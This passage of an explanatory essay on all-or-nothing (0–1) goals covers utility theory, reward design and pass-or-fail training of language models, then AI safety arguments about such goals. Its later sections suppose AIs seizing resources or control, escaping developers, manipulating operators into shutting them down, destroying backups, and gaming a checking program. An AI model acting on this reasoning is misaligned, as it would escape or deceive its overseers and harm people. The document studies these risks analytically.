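When a person has several concerns, a separate target for each can also fail to explain their utility. Suppose a recipient gives an early, cheap delivery a utility of 1, an early, expensive one 0.8, a late, cheap one 0.8, and a late, expensive one 0. Suppose also that each number is the probability that the delivery meets both an unknown deadline and an unknown budget. The early, expensive delivery and the late, cheap one would each succeed with probability 0.8, so both would succeed with probability at least 0.6. In those cases the budget allows the expensive price and the deadline allows the late date, so a late, expensive delivery would succeed too, which contradicts its utility of 0. *On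 Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows more generally that a utility with several attributes doesn't always have a target-based form. The θ construction still works here because it uses one threshold for the overall utility, but that threshold is no longer a deadline or a budget.

Abbas and Matheson instead use a known target that changes with the lottery. For a lottery with a continuous range of results, they find the target for which the probability of reaching it equals the lottery's expected utility. With the square-root utility, a lottery that is equally likely to pay any amount from £0 to £100 has an expected utility of ⅔, so its target is £33.33. If the payments run only from £0 to £50, the expected utility is about 0.47 and the target is about £26.43.

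A manager who kept the first target would wrongly choose the £0–£50 lottery over a sure £30, because the lottery has a one-third chance of reaching £33.33 and the £30 has none. The sure £30 has a higher expected utility, about 0.55 compared with the lottery's 0.47.

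## If the final goal is scored 0 or 1, how are steps towards it valued?

The value of a step towards a 0–1 goal is the probability that the agent will meet the goal after taking it, so steps can have many values even though outcomes have only two.

### Terminal and instrumental value

An agent values something terminally if it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants the thing because of what that thing makes likely. The recipient terminally values having her parcel by Friday. She values the parcel being on the van only instrumentally, and would stop caring about the van if she learned it had broken down. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it.

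Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, explains the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with an example that happens to use a 0–1 utility. A man's sister has pneumonia, and his utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't, so these are the expected utilities of his two actions. Penicillin has no utility of its own. If he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, although his utility function would be the same.

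Yudkowsky compares utility and expected utility to two data types in a programming language that never converts one into the other, and he calls confusing them a "type error". His distinction is the one between u and U in the first section, and the four-step argument contains this type error.

In the penicillin example, each action leads directly to an outcome, so there are no intermediate steps to value. When a plan does have intermediate steps, Yudkowsky regards their instrumental value as a shortcut for planning. If getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, a shopper can aim to get into the car without working out the rest of the trip each time. The shortcut fails when a particular way of taking the step doesn't lead to the goal. For example, tearing off the car's door with a steam shovel would get the shopper into the car but not to the supermarket.

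### Terminal and proximal utility functions

In *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, Ozzie Gooen similarly distinguishes terminal utility functions, which describe an agent's ultimate values, from proximal ones, which describe its preferences over particular actions or states of the world. His example of a terminal function assigns 5 to each unit of the agent's own happiness, 3 to each unit of a family member's happiness and 1 to each unit of "interestingness in the universe". His proximal example assigns 5 to gaining a dollar, −30 to an average headache and 10 to seeing a family member smile. The numbers in the proximal example estimate how much each event affects the terminal values.

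Gooen's terminal function is graded, because more happiness always scores higher. But his distinction between terminal and proximal functions also works when the terminal function has just two values. The proximal function then gives the value of each step as the change in the probability of reaching the goal. If a parcel has a 0.6 chance of arriving in time when it is at the local depot and a 0.9 chance once it is on the van, moving it onto the van is worth 0.3.

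A fixed list of such numbers can only be approximate, because the value of a step depends on the agent's situation. Suppose the recipient can order the same item from a second shop, which has a 0.6 chance of delivering in time whatever happens to the first parcel. If the first parcel is at the depot, the second order raises her chance of having the item by Friday from 0.6 to 0.84, so it is worth 0.24. If the first parcel is on the van, the second order raises her chance from 0.9 to 0.96, so it is worth only 0.06.

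A commenter asked Gooen whether a proximal utility function should be called a value function instead. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. The name suits proximal utilities because they come from expected utilities.

### Plans with several steps

Suppose the shop can send the parcel by air or by road. By air, it has a 0.7 chance of catching the evening flight. It then has a 0.8 chance of arriving by Friday if it catches the flight and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. By road, its chance is 0.60. Sending it by air is worth

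0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59,

so the recipient should choose road, even though a parcel that has caught the flight is more likely to arrive in time than one on the road.

Her later options also matter. If she could transfer a parcel that missed the flight to a courier with a 0.2 chance of delivering it in time, air would be worth 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, which is better than road. To value a step, we therefore need to know what the agent will do afterwards. The usual assumption is that it will always choose the best available action. The value V(s) of a state s is then

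- 1 if the agent has secured the goal,
- 0 if the agent can no longer meet the goal,
- the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) otherwise,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state here is a snapshot, but it must include everything that affects the agent's chances. For the runner who wants to run every day for a year, it must record whether she has already missed a day.

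These are called Bellman equations. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) gives a version that allows for an opponent who tries to prevent success.

For example, a traveller has £2 and needs £4 for the last bus home. He can bet any whole number of pounds that he has on a game that he wins with probability 0.4. If he wins he gains the amount he bet, and if he loses he loses it. The equations give these values:

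| Money | £0 | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting home | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Best bet | none | £1 | £2 | £1 | none |

With £2, betting everything gives the traveller a 0.4 chance of success. Betting £1 is worse, because it gives him 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352. Although he doesn't care about money for its own sake and his final outcomes have only two scores, each of the five amounts has a different instrumental value. The first pound adds 0.16 to his chance of success, and the fourth adds 0.36.

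The equations can have more than one solution if the agent can wait. Suppose an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or make its only attempt at the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Then V = max(V, 0.6), which every number from 0.6 to 1 satisfies. The true value is the smallest solution, as *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* states for the general case. A program that settled on 1 would assign waiting a higher value than making the attempt, and might wait forever. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) shows that if the process has finitely many states and no choice of actions, the solution is unique once we assign 0 to every state from which the goal can't be reached.

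### Rewards for reaching a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to a high total. Suppose it gets 1 for meeting the goal, which ends the task, and 0 at every other step. Its total is then 1 or 0, so its expected total is the probability that it meets the goal. Rewarding the same goal in other ways can change which plan is best.

Developers often discount later rewards, making them count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 at step t counts as 0.99ᵗ. A plan with a 0.90 chance of success at step 1 is worth 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A plan with a 0.95 chance at step 10 is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.859. The agent chooses the first plan, although the second is more likely to succeed. Its preferences still satisfy the VNM axioms, but its utility is no longer 0–1, because success has a different utility at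 each step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can reproduce discounting by changing the probability that the process ends. If there is a 1% chance before each step that the process will end in failure, an agent without discounting makes the same choices as the discounting agent. The second plan's actual probability of success is then about 0.859. The discount therefore acts like the unknown deadlines in the previous section, and the discounting agent behaves as if the process might end early even when there is no danger of that.

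Discounting solves the problem of endless waiting. The equation in the waiting example becomes V = max(0.99V, 0.594), and its only solution is 0.594.

If every step earns a reward of 0 or 1, the total is the number of steps that earned 1. Suppose a delivery robot has ten parcels and gets 1 for each that arrives in time. One plan delivers exactly six in time, and another has an even chance of delivering all ten or none. The expected totals are 6 and 5, so the robot chooses the first plan. If its goal were to deliver all ten in time, it would choose the second, because that plan has a 0.5 chance of success and the first has none.

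A reward given only at the end provides little information about which steps helped, so a developer may want to reward progress too. But a bonus for a step can lead the program to pursue that step at the expense of the goal. If catching the flight adds 0.3 to the reward, sending the parcel by air has an expected reward of 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.80. The program then prefers air to road, although road is more likely to get the parcel there in time.

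Rewarding each *change* in V avoids this problem. In the original example, the recipient's best option before she chooses is road, so V starts at 0.60. If she chooses air and the parcel catches the flight, V rises to 0.8, for a reward of 0.20. Delivery in time then raises V to 1, for another 0.20. If the parcel misses the flight, V falls to 0.1, for a reward of −0.50, and late delivery lowers V to 0, for a further −0.10. Without discounting, the total is 0.40 after any success and −0.60 after any failure. Adding 0.60 to both gives the original scores of 1 and 0. Errors in the developer's estimates for the intermediate states don't affect the total, because each estimate is added on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it.

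### Which preferences can rewards represent?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which is roughly that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The VNM axioms don't guarantee this if the reward can depend only on the current step. When the outcomes are histories, the axioms imply a utility for each whole history, but not a way to divide it among the steps.

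Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that we can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before the step. For the runner, the reward for missing a day is −1 if it is her first missed day and 0 if she has already missed one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider three further axioms, each stronger than the last:

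- **Memorylessness.** The agent's preference between two ways of continuing doesn't depend on how it reached the current state. Each step then has a reward r and a positive multiplier m, and the utility of a history is r for its first step plus m times the utility of the rest.
- **Additivity.** How strongly the agent prefers one continuation to another, as measured by the risks it will take, doesn't depend on the earlier steps either. Every multiplier can then be 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards.
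- **Path-obliviousness.** Only the first and last states matter. The utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ.

They say that path-obliviousness suits chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics or diving, where the judges score the whole performance. Path-obliviousness also suits the recipient's goal. If φ is 1 when the parcel has arrived in time and 0 otherwise, any history that starts before delivery has a utility of 1 or 0.

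The runner's goal violates memorylessness if the state doesn't record missed days. She normally prefers running tomorrow to resting, but after a missed day she is indifferent, because she has already failed. For goals like this, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more of the past in the state. If the state records whether she has missed a day, her goal is path-oblivious, with φ equal to 1 until she misses a day and 0 afterwards.

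Bowling and colleagues instead add a single axiom that gives each step t a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1. Let A and B be any two lotteries over what happens next, and write γ for γ(t). The agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ), and B otherwise
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1+γ), and A otherwise

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

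So putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t). For example, suppose t is a day of waiting, A is delivery and B is no delivery. If the recipient doesn't mind waiting, γ(t) is 1, and both mixtures give her an even chance of delivery. If a day's wait reduces the value of delivery by 1%, γ(t) is 0.99.

The discount is therefore part of the agent's preferences, so a developer who changes it for convenience changes the goal. A discount of 1 at every step gives an ordinary sum of rewards, and a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A discount of 0 at some step means nothing after that step matters.

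Discounts of 0 let rewards represent the runner's goal even if nothing records her missed days. Each day she runs has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, while each day she misses has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0. Her total for the year is 0 if she runs every day and −1 if she doesn't, so adding 1 gives a 0–1 utility.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, given their assumptions about what the reward hypothesis means, it holds if and only if preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and their extra axiom.

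### Training language models on pass or fail

Developers use pass-or-fail rewards to train language models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The model answers each question several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and the developer adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) work out what several versions of this procedure maximise.

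Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. The simplest version, REINFORCE, maximises the average of p over the questions, which is the probability of reaching the goal when the question is chosen at random. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, approximately maximises the average of log p. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, approximately maximises the average of arcsin √p.

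With only one question, the three versions have the same aim, because all three functions increase with p. With more questions, they can disagree about which model is better:

| | p on question 1 | p on question 2 | Average p | Average log p | Average arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.500 | −1.20 | 0.785 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | −0.75 | 0.760 |

Model A is better on the first and third measures, but B is better on the second, because the logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily.

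*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the logarithm of p is the right objective, since it is standard in other machine learning with right-or-wrong answers. In all the paper's tests, a method designed to approximate this objective outperformed GRPO and another standard method. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of p to p itself. They note that a sufficiently flexible model would maximise all of these objectives by answering every question correctly, though the choice of objective may affect how training proceeds.

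The average of log p is not the expected value of any score for individual answers. Suppose a model C has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, the reverse of A's, so that both models have the same average log p. If a coin toss decides which of them answers each question, the probability is 0.5 on both questions and the average log p is −0.69, which is better than either model alone. But under the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each of them. A training procedure can therefore mark every answer 0 or 1 and still rank models in a way that violates the VNM axioms.

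Pass-or-fail rewards also don't distinguish between correct answers, so a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives a variety of them (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which breaks the tie. In one of Dymetman's examples, the original model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and is wrong the other half of the time. As the weight on the penalty approaches 0, the best probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

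With any penalty above 0, the best model still makes some mistakes. If the penalty has weight β, Dymetman's formula implies that the best model in this example is right with probability e^(1/β)/(e^(1/β) + 1), which is about 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.2. So training with this penalty doesn't simply maximise the probability of success, even when every answer scores 0 or 1. Dymetman also argues that real models usually can't match the ideal probabilities, and that weakening the penalty then tends to make them repeat a few correct answers.

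None of these methods gives partial credit. A nearly correct proof gets the same 0 as nonsense, even though it may be an important step towards a correct one. Davis and Recht point out that training on correct answers can't make progress if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer.

### Does a trained system value its reward?

A training reward need not be what the trained system values. The developer uses the reward to adjust the system, and systems with different values can earn the same rewards. One system might value giving correct answers, another might value having the checking program accept its answers, and a third might only have learned methods that usually work. If the checking program made no mistakes during training, the developer could not tell the first two apart by their rewards. But if the program later accepted a wrong answer that was easier to produce,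 the second system, unlike the first, would have a reason to give it.

Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's preferences to differ from those of the agent receiving the rewards. Their theorem gives conditions under which a reward can represent the designer's preferences, but it doesn't predict what an agent trained on that reward will value.

Pass-or-fail training is only weak evidence that a system has a 0–1 terminal utility. A system trained this way might value short proofs more than long ones if short proofs passed more often, even though the reward ignored length. Training on graded rewards might also produce a system with an all-or-nothing goal. Either system might also have preferences too inconsistent for any VNM utility to represent.

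## Does a 0–1 goal limit what an agent will do?

A 0–1 goal limits how good an outcome can be but does not by itself limit what the agent will do to make success more likely. An agent that is 99% sure of meeting its goal still prefers any action that would make it 99.9% sure. Such a goal restrains the agent only if further action would not help or if the goal rules out certain means.

### The argument from ever higher goal probability

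An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more wire and more factories. An AI whose goal is to make ten seems safer, because ten are easy to make and we might hope it would then stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected this hope in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, he argued that once such an AI has apparently made ten paperclips, it always gains more by becoming more certain that it has made ten than by doing nothing. It could therefore turn most of the resources it can reach into equipment for making and checking paperclips. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion".

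Suppose each paperclip has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, and the AI can't tell which ones are. Making spares affects its chances as follows:

| Paperclips made | Chance of at least ten sound ones | Chance of exactly ten sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 11 | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.006 |
| 13 | 0.999993 | 0.0003 |

If the goal is to have at least ten paperclips, each spare paperclip raises the chance of success by less than the one before, but the chance never reaches 1. The AI has no other use for the wire, so even the smallest gain is worth having.

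Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour "entrenchment" and derive it from three assumptions. The AI maximises expected utility, it assigns positive probability to every possible event, and its utility depends only on whether it has met or exceeded its goal. In their example, an AI that wants a thousand paperclips makes a million and is 99.999% confident of success. It still keeps making and checking paperclips, until it is competing with humanity for resources.

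Growing confidence doesn't make such an AI more relaxed. Let p be the probability that it has already met its goal in a way that nothing can undo, and let s(a) be the chance that action a would bring success if it has not. The goal probability of a is then

p + (1−p)s(a).

For any p below 1, the best action is the one with the highest s(a). The AI acts as if it had failed, because its actions matter only in that case. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the AI gains less by acting, but the same action is still best.

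The argument also covers goals that someone could undo later. A common example is an AI that only wants to keep one particular house standing. It may need very little to maintain the house, but more power would help it prevent fires, floods and demolition orders. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence prefers plans with a higher probability of success. It would therefore favour direct control over plans that rely on other agents' decisions, other things being equal. An agent with a 0–1 goal cares only about the probability of success, so it has no other considerations to weigh against direct control.

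A 0–1 utility can put the line between success and failure anywhere, so an achievable goal may also be very large. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same website, points out that an AI that can be fully satisfied might still need a whole solar system or galaxy to get there.

### When the argument fails

The argument works only if an action raises the probability of reaching the goal, and checking doesn't always do so. Suppose the AI makes ten paperclips and gives success a probability of 0.904. After inspecting them, it raises this to 1 if it finds no fault or lowers it to 0 if it finds one. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is still 0.904. The inspection helps only if the AI can replace the faulty paperclips, which it can't do if it has run out of wire.

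A deadline can have the same effect. If the AI wants ten paperclips by noon, nothing it does after noon can change whether it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson agree that goals with a date may be especially resistant to entrenchment, but note that an AI that is unsure of the time might carry on. It can act on even a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast. Before noon, the deadline restrains the AI only by ruling out plans that take too long.

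Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. The goal is graded, since an earlier delivery is better. After the delivery, the AI still has a reason to check the carton if it might have brought the wrong one, and to go back if necessary. If its goal were instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, it would no longer have that reason once the ten minutes were over.

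If the goal is an exact number of paperclips, the AI has no reason to make spares. An eleventh paperclip cuts the chance of having exactly ten sound ones from 0.904 to 0.099 (last column of the table). But the AI could still count and recount the paperclips, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, and replace any that are faulty. They suggest that some goals may let an AI reach an equilibrium in which no available action would raise its chance of success.

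Further action may also put the goal at risk. Suppose the AI with the house thinks it has a 0.999 chance of standing at the end of the year. Seizing control of the region would raise this chance to 0.9999 if nobody resisted, but lower it to 0.5 if someone did. Seizing control is worthwhile only if the chance of resistance is below 0.0009/0.4999, or about 0.18%. A weak AI would leave the region alone, but an AI that could take over with little risk of resistance would seize control, so this limit becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable.

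Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to earn it. He also warns against assuming that acquiring resources would involve little that a superintelligence doesn't want, because we may not know what it wants. This warning has less force for an agent with a 0–1 goal, because we know that the only thing it wants to avoid is a lower probability of achieving that goal. It would not mind spending its time on becoming a billionaire unless the delay reduced its chance of success.

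The risk argument is also weaker when nothing can undo a success. If the AI wants ten paperclips to have existed at some point, a war could reduce its chance of success only if there haven't been ten paperclips yet. In the formula above, the war can lower s(a) but not p.

Finally, the goal may limit the means an agent can use. The automated trader in the section on world states succeeds only if it follows a rule, so it can't improve its chances by breaking the rule. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes a similar goal for the paperclip AI, to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The commenter thinks an AI that could understand "make ten paperclips" could understand the rest too. The AI would fail at this goal if it carried on after the tenth paperclip. But it could do its extra checking before it finished the tenth, so the goal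 would still need a deadline or a limit on preparation.

Developers can sometimes remove an AI's reason for dangerous action by satisfying its preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an AI with unintended but easily satisfied preferences is dangerous only when its incentives make circumventing the developers the best way to satisfy them. For an AI with a pure 0–1 goal, this approach works only if cooperation makes the goal at least as likely as escape does. If cooperation gives a goal probability of 0.999 and escape gives 0.9991, the AI will try to escape.

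### Why having nothing to gain doesn't mean stopping

When no action can change the probability of reaching the goal, all actions have the same expected utility. For example, if the deadline has passed, the AI is indifferent between switching itself off, making more paperclips and dismantling the factory. Its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms whichever it does, so the axioms and the utility function together don't predict its behaviour.

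The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. A program that picks the first action on a list might stop if "do nothing" is at the top, while one that picks at random might do almost anything. The designer can add a rule that favours inaction, but that rule doesn't follow from the goal. It also has no effect unless the tie is exact, so an AI that sees another check raising its probability of success by one in a trillion will still make the check.

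Ties between plans are probably rare while success is uncertain, because two plans will seldom have exactly the same chance of success. Once success or failure is certain, every plan has the same chance, so they all tie.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, Simon thought that people use rules of thumb to find an acceptable answer and then move on to the next problem.

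An agent with a 0–1 goal, like a satisficer, divides outcomes into good enough and not good enough. The two can behave alike when there is no risk, since each accepts any option that is sure to meet the goal, but they differ when success is uncertain. Suppose the parcel recipient looks at economy, standard and express delivery in that order, with goal probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A satisficer who accepts any probability above one half takes standard and doesn't look at express. An agent that maximises its goal probability takes express, provided that looking at more options doesn't reduce its chance of success.

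Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips and which is satisfied once its expected utility reaches 9. It can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, because its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. He contrasts it with a maximiser whose utility is bounded, which might obsessively count its paperclips. A 0–1 agent is a maximiser of that kind, while Armstrong's satisficer applies the threshold rule for lotteries to an expected number of paperclips.

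A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests replacing the threshold with a utility function that is 1 when the original utility exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The resulting 0–1 agent makes some different choices from the satisficer. Offered either a sure 20 paperclips or a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none, Armstrong's satisficer accepts either, because both have an expected number above its threshold of 9. The 0–1 agent strictly prefers the sure 20, which meets its target with probability 1 instead of 0.9. The satisficer would even accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10.

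Armstrong argues that his satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility, so becoming one would give the satisficer at least as much expected utility as staying as it is. If rewriting itself is simpler than working out a complicated plan, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its threshold.

This shows that a satisficer would accept rewriting itself as a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If an ordinary plan also reaches the threshold, the two options tie. A commenter gave an example where the satisficer does have to change. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected number before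 the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected number to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

Another commenter replied that Sally could instead choose a complete strategy before the toss and keep to it. Armstrong accepted the point but concluded that a satisficer who plans this way would often already behave like a maximiser.

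Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again does not help either. Armstrong argues that the AI would then blind itself or turn itself off after reaching the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

*Can we just make it lazy?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about a lazy person who can easily create a much harder-working mind and hands the work to it. An agent with a 0–1 goal isn't lazy to begin with. It would build a helper whenever doing so raised the probability of meeting its goal, and it would be indifferent to whether the helper kept working after the goal was met, unless that put the goal at risk.

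### Attitude to risk

Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it has at least one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It prefers a 1% chance of a million paperclips to a certain 999,999, because 999,999 falls short of the goal. It also prefers a certain million to a gamble with a 99% chance of a trillion and a 1% chance of none, because the gamble might miss the goal and paperclips beyond a million add no utility. An agent that valued each paperclip equally would make the opposite choice both times.

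So the AI takes extreme risks when it would otherwise fall short and refuses even small risks when it can be sure of success. It refuses them because its utility has a maximum. An agent that valued each paperclip equally up to a million, and no further ones, would also take the sure million. But that agent would give a sure 999,999 a utility of 0.999999 and take it over the 1% chance. The AI gambles instead because its utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the target.

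The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler in this position in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose he has $50, needs $100, and can make even-money bets that he wins 40% of the time. If he always stakes the same amount until he reaches $100 or has nothing, his chances are:

| Stake | Chance of reaching $100 |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.4 |
| $25 | 0.31 |
| $10 | 0.12 |
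| $5 | 0.017 |
| $1 | 0.0000000016 |

With $1 bets, he succeeds about 1.6 times in a billion. The reason is that each dollar he stakes loses 20 cents on average. If P is his chance of success, he ends with $100P on average, so

100P = 50 − 0.2 × (average total staked).

If the gambler stakes all $50 at once, he reaches his goal with probability 0.4. With $1 bets, he stakes nearly $250 in total on average before he finishes, and loses almost the whole $50 on average.

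A 0–1 goal makes a gambler bold or timid depending on the odds. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against him, no strategy beats "bold play", which means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The traveller who bet his £2 because he needed £4 for the bus home was following this strategy. If the gambler won 60% of the time instead, staking everything would fail 40% of the time, while $1 bets would fail only about 1.6 times in a billion.

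A similar calculation could lead an AI to prefer one drastic action to many cautious ones. If each step gives operators another chance to stop the AI, a plan with a hundred small steps may be less likely to succeed than one with a single large step. But the slow plan may be better if each step gives the AI useful information and carries little risk of interference.

### All failures count alike

An agent with a 0–1 goal gives a near miss and a catastrophic failure the same score. For the paperclip AI, whose goal is a million paperclips, 999,999 paperclips in a peaceful world and no paperclips in a ruined one are both worth 0. Suppose one plan has a 0.500 chance of success and does no damage if it fails, while another has a 0.501 chance of success and destroys a city if it fails. The AI chooses the second. It also gives all successes the same score, so it would choose a plan that succeeded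 by destroying the city over a harmless plan that was slightly less likely to succeed.

Ice-hockey teams behave similarly near the end of a match. A team that is one goal down often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, although this makes it more likely to concede again. Losing by two goals is no worse for the team than losing by one, so it accepts a larger expected losing margin for a better chance of drawing level. This is harmless in hockey because the size of the defeat matters very little.

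Goals that sound benevolent have the same property, including Paul W's goal of avoiding any global catastrophe in some period. Once a catastrophe has happened, an agent with this goal has no reason to help the survivors or to prevent a worse catastrophe. Even before one happens, it would accept a much higher chance of human extinction in exchange for a slightly lower total chance of catastrophe.

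The threat of punishment after failure can't deter an agent with a 0–1 goal, because failure already has the lowest possible score. Developers can influence the agent only by changing how likely each action is to succeed.

### Shutdown-seeking AI as a test case

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. We can write this as a utility of 1 if the AI shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. Such an AI would be useless if it could reach its off switch at once, so its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them after it has completed tasks for people.

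The obstacles can also act as tripwires. For example, designers who worry that an AI will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. An AI that couldn't break the code would have to earn access by doing its work. One that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down, which would both reveal the dangerous ability and remove the threat.

The proposal is a good test because shutdown seems to avoid the argument that an agent will keep acting to make its goal more probable. An AI can keep checking its paperclips after making a thousand of them, but it can't do anything after shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI can falsely believe it has made a thousand paperclips but perhaps can't falsely believe it no longer exists. Gallow uses a similar example against the claim that every agent will try to survive. An AI has no reason to protect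 itself if its only goal is its own death and it can achieve this immediately.

But the AI can still act before it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that tries to disempower humanity first, in case a failed attempt to shut down would prevent it from ever trying again. They reply that people might then block the shutdown, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. People who noticed the danger could also let it shut down at once. The same trade-off restrained the AI with the house, and in both cases it becomes weaker if the AI can act without much risk of resistance.

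Goldstein and Robinson warn that if the shutdown can be temporary, the AI might first set up defences against people who could disable it for good while it was off. They think an AI that wants permanent shutdown would have less reason to do so, but it would worry that somebody might switch it on again. It could be certain that it was still running without knowing whether it would stay off. If it thought its operators had a 40% chance of restarting it, pressing the button would achieve its goal with a probability of only 0.6, and destroying its backups might raise that considerably. In an extreme case that Goldstein and Robinson describe, the AI regards all its copies, or even similar systems, as itself, and might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that none of them survived.

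Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI that wanted to shut down would manipulate people into shutting it down. If finishing its work leads to shutdown with probability 0.95 and frightening its operators leads to shutdown with probability 0.99, an agent that assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else will frighten them, however much damage this does. The usual policy of switching off a misbehaving AI then rewards misbehaviour.

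Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the obstacles correctly. They suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without turning it off completely. They also argue that designers can learn from an AI that shuts down too easily and improve the next one. But if the AI's utility is 1 for a shutdown at any time, a delay alone won't deter it from misbehaving. Either the slow shutdown has to reduce the chance that the AI ever shuts down completely, or the AI has to prefer an earlier shutdown, in which case its goal is no longer 0–1. Learning from mistakes also requires that no AI does irreparable harm while trying to force its own shutdown.

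The AI might also build other AIs to help with its tasks, and these might not share its goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would face the same difficulties in controlling them as people do, and so would have a reason to make them safe. But that reason covers only dangers to its own shutdown, so it would have no reason to prevent the helpers from harming people after it was off.

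Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a stricter standard. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A shutdown-seeking AI fails this standard by design, because it aims to cause its own shutdown. Thornley's theorems suggest that the standard is hard to meet, since agents that satisfy some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

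Goldstein and Robinson think their proposed goal would be easier to train than one that balances shutdown exactly against other aims, because developers could reward an AI each time it pressed a shutdown button. They concede that the AI might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. The AI would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it.

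## Can other values be added to a 0–1 goal?

An agent can combine a 0–1 goal with other values, but some ways of combining them violate the VNM axioms. Let g be the goal score of an outcome, which is 1 or 0, and let v be something else the agent cares about, such as money. The following four methods all give a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries:

| Method | What the agent maximises | Independence | Continuity |
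|---|---|---|---|
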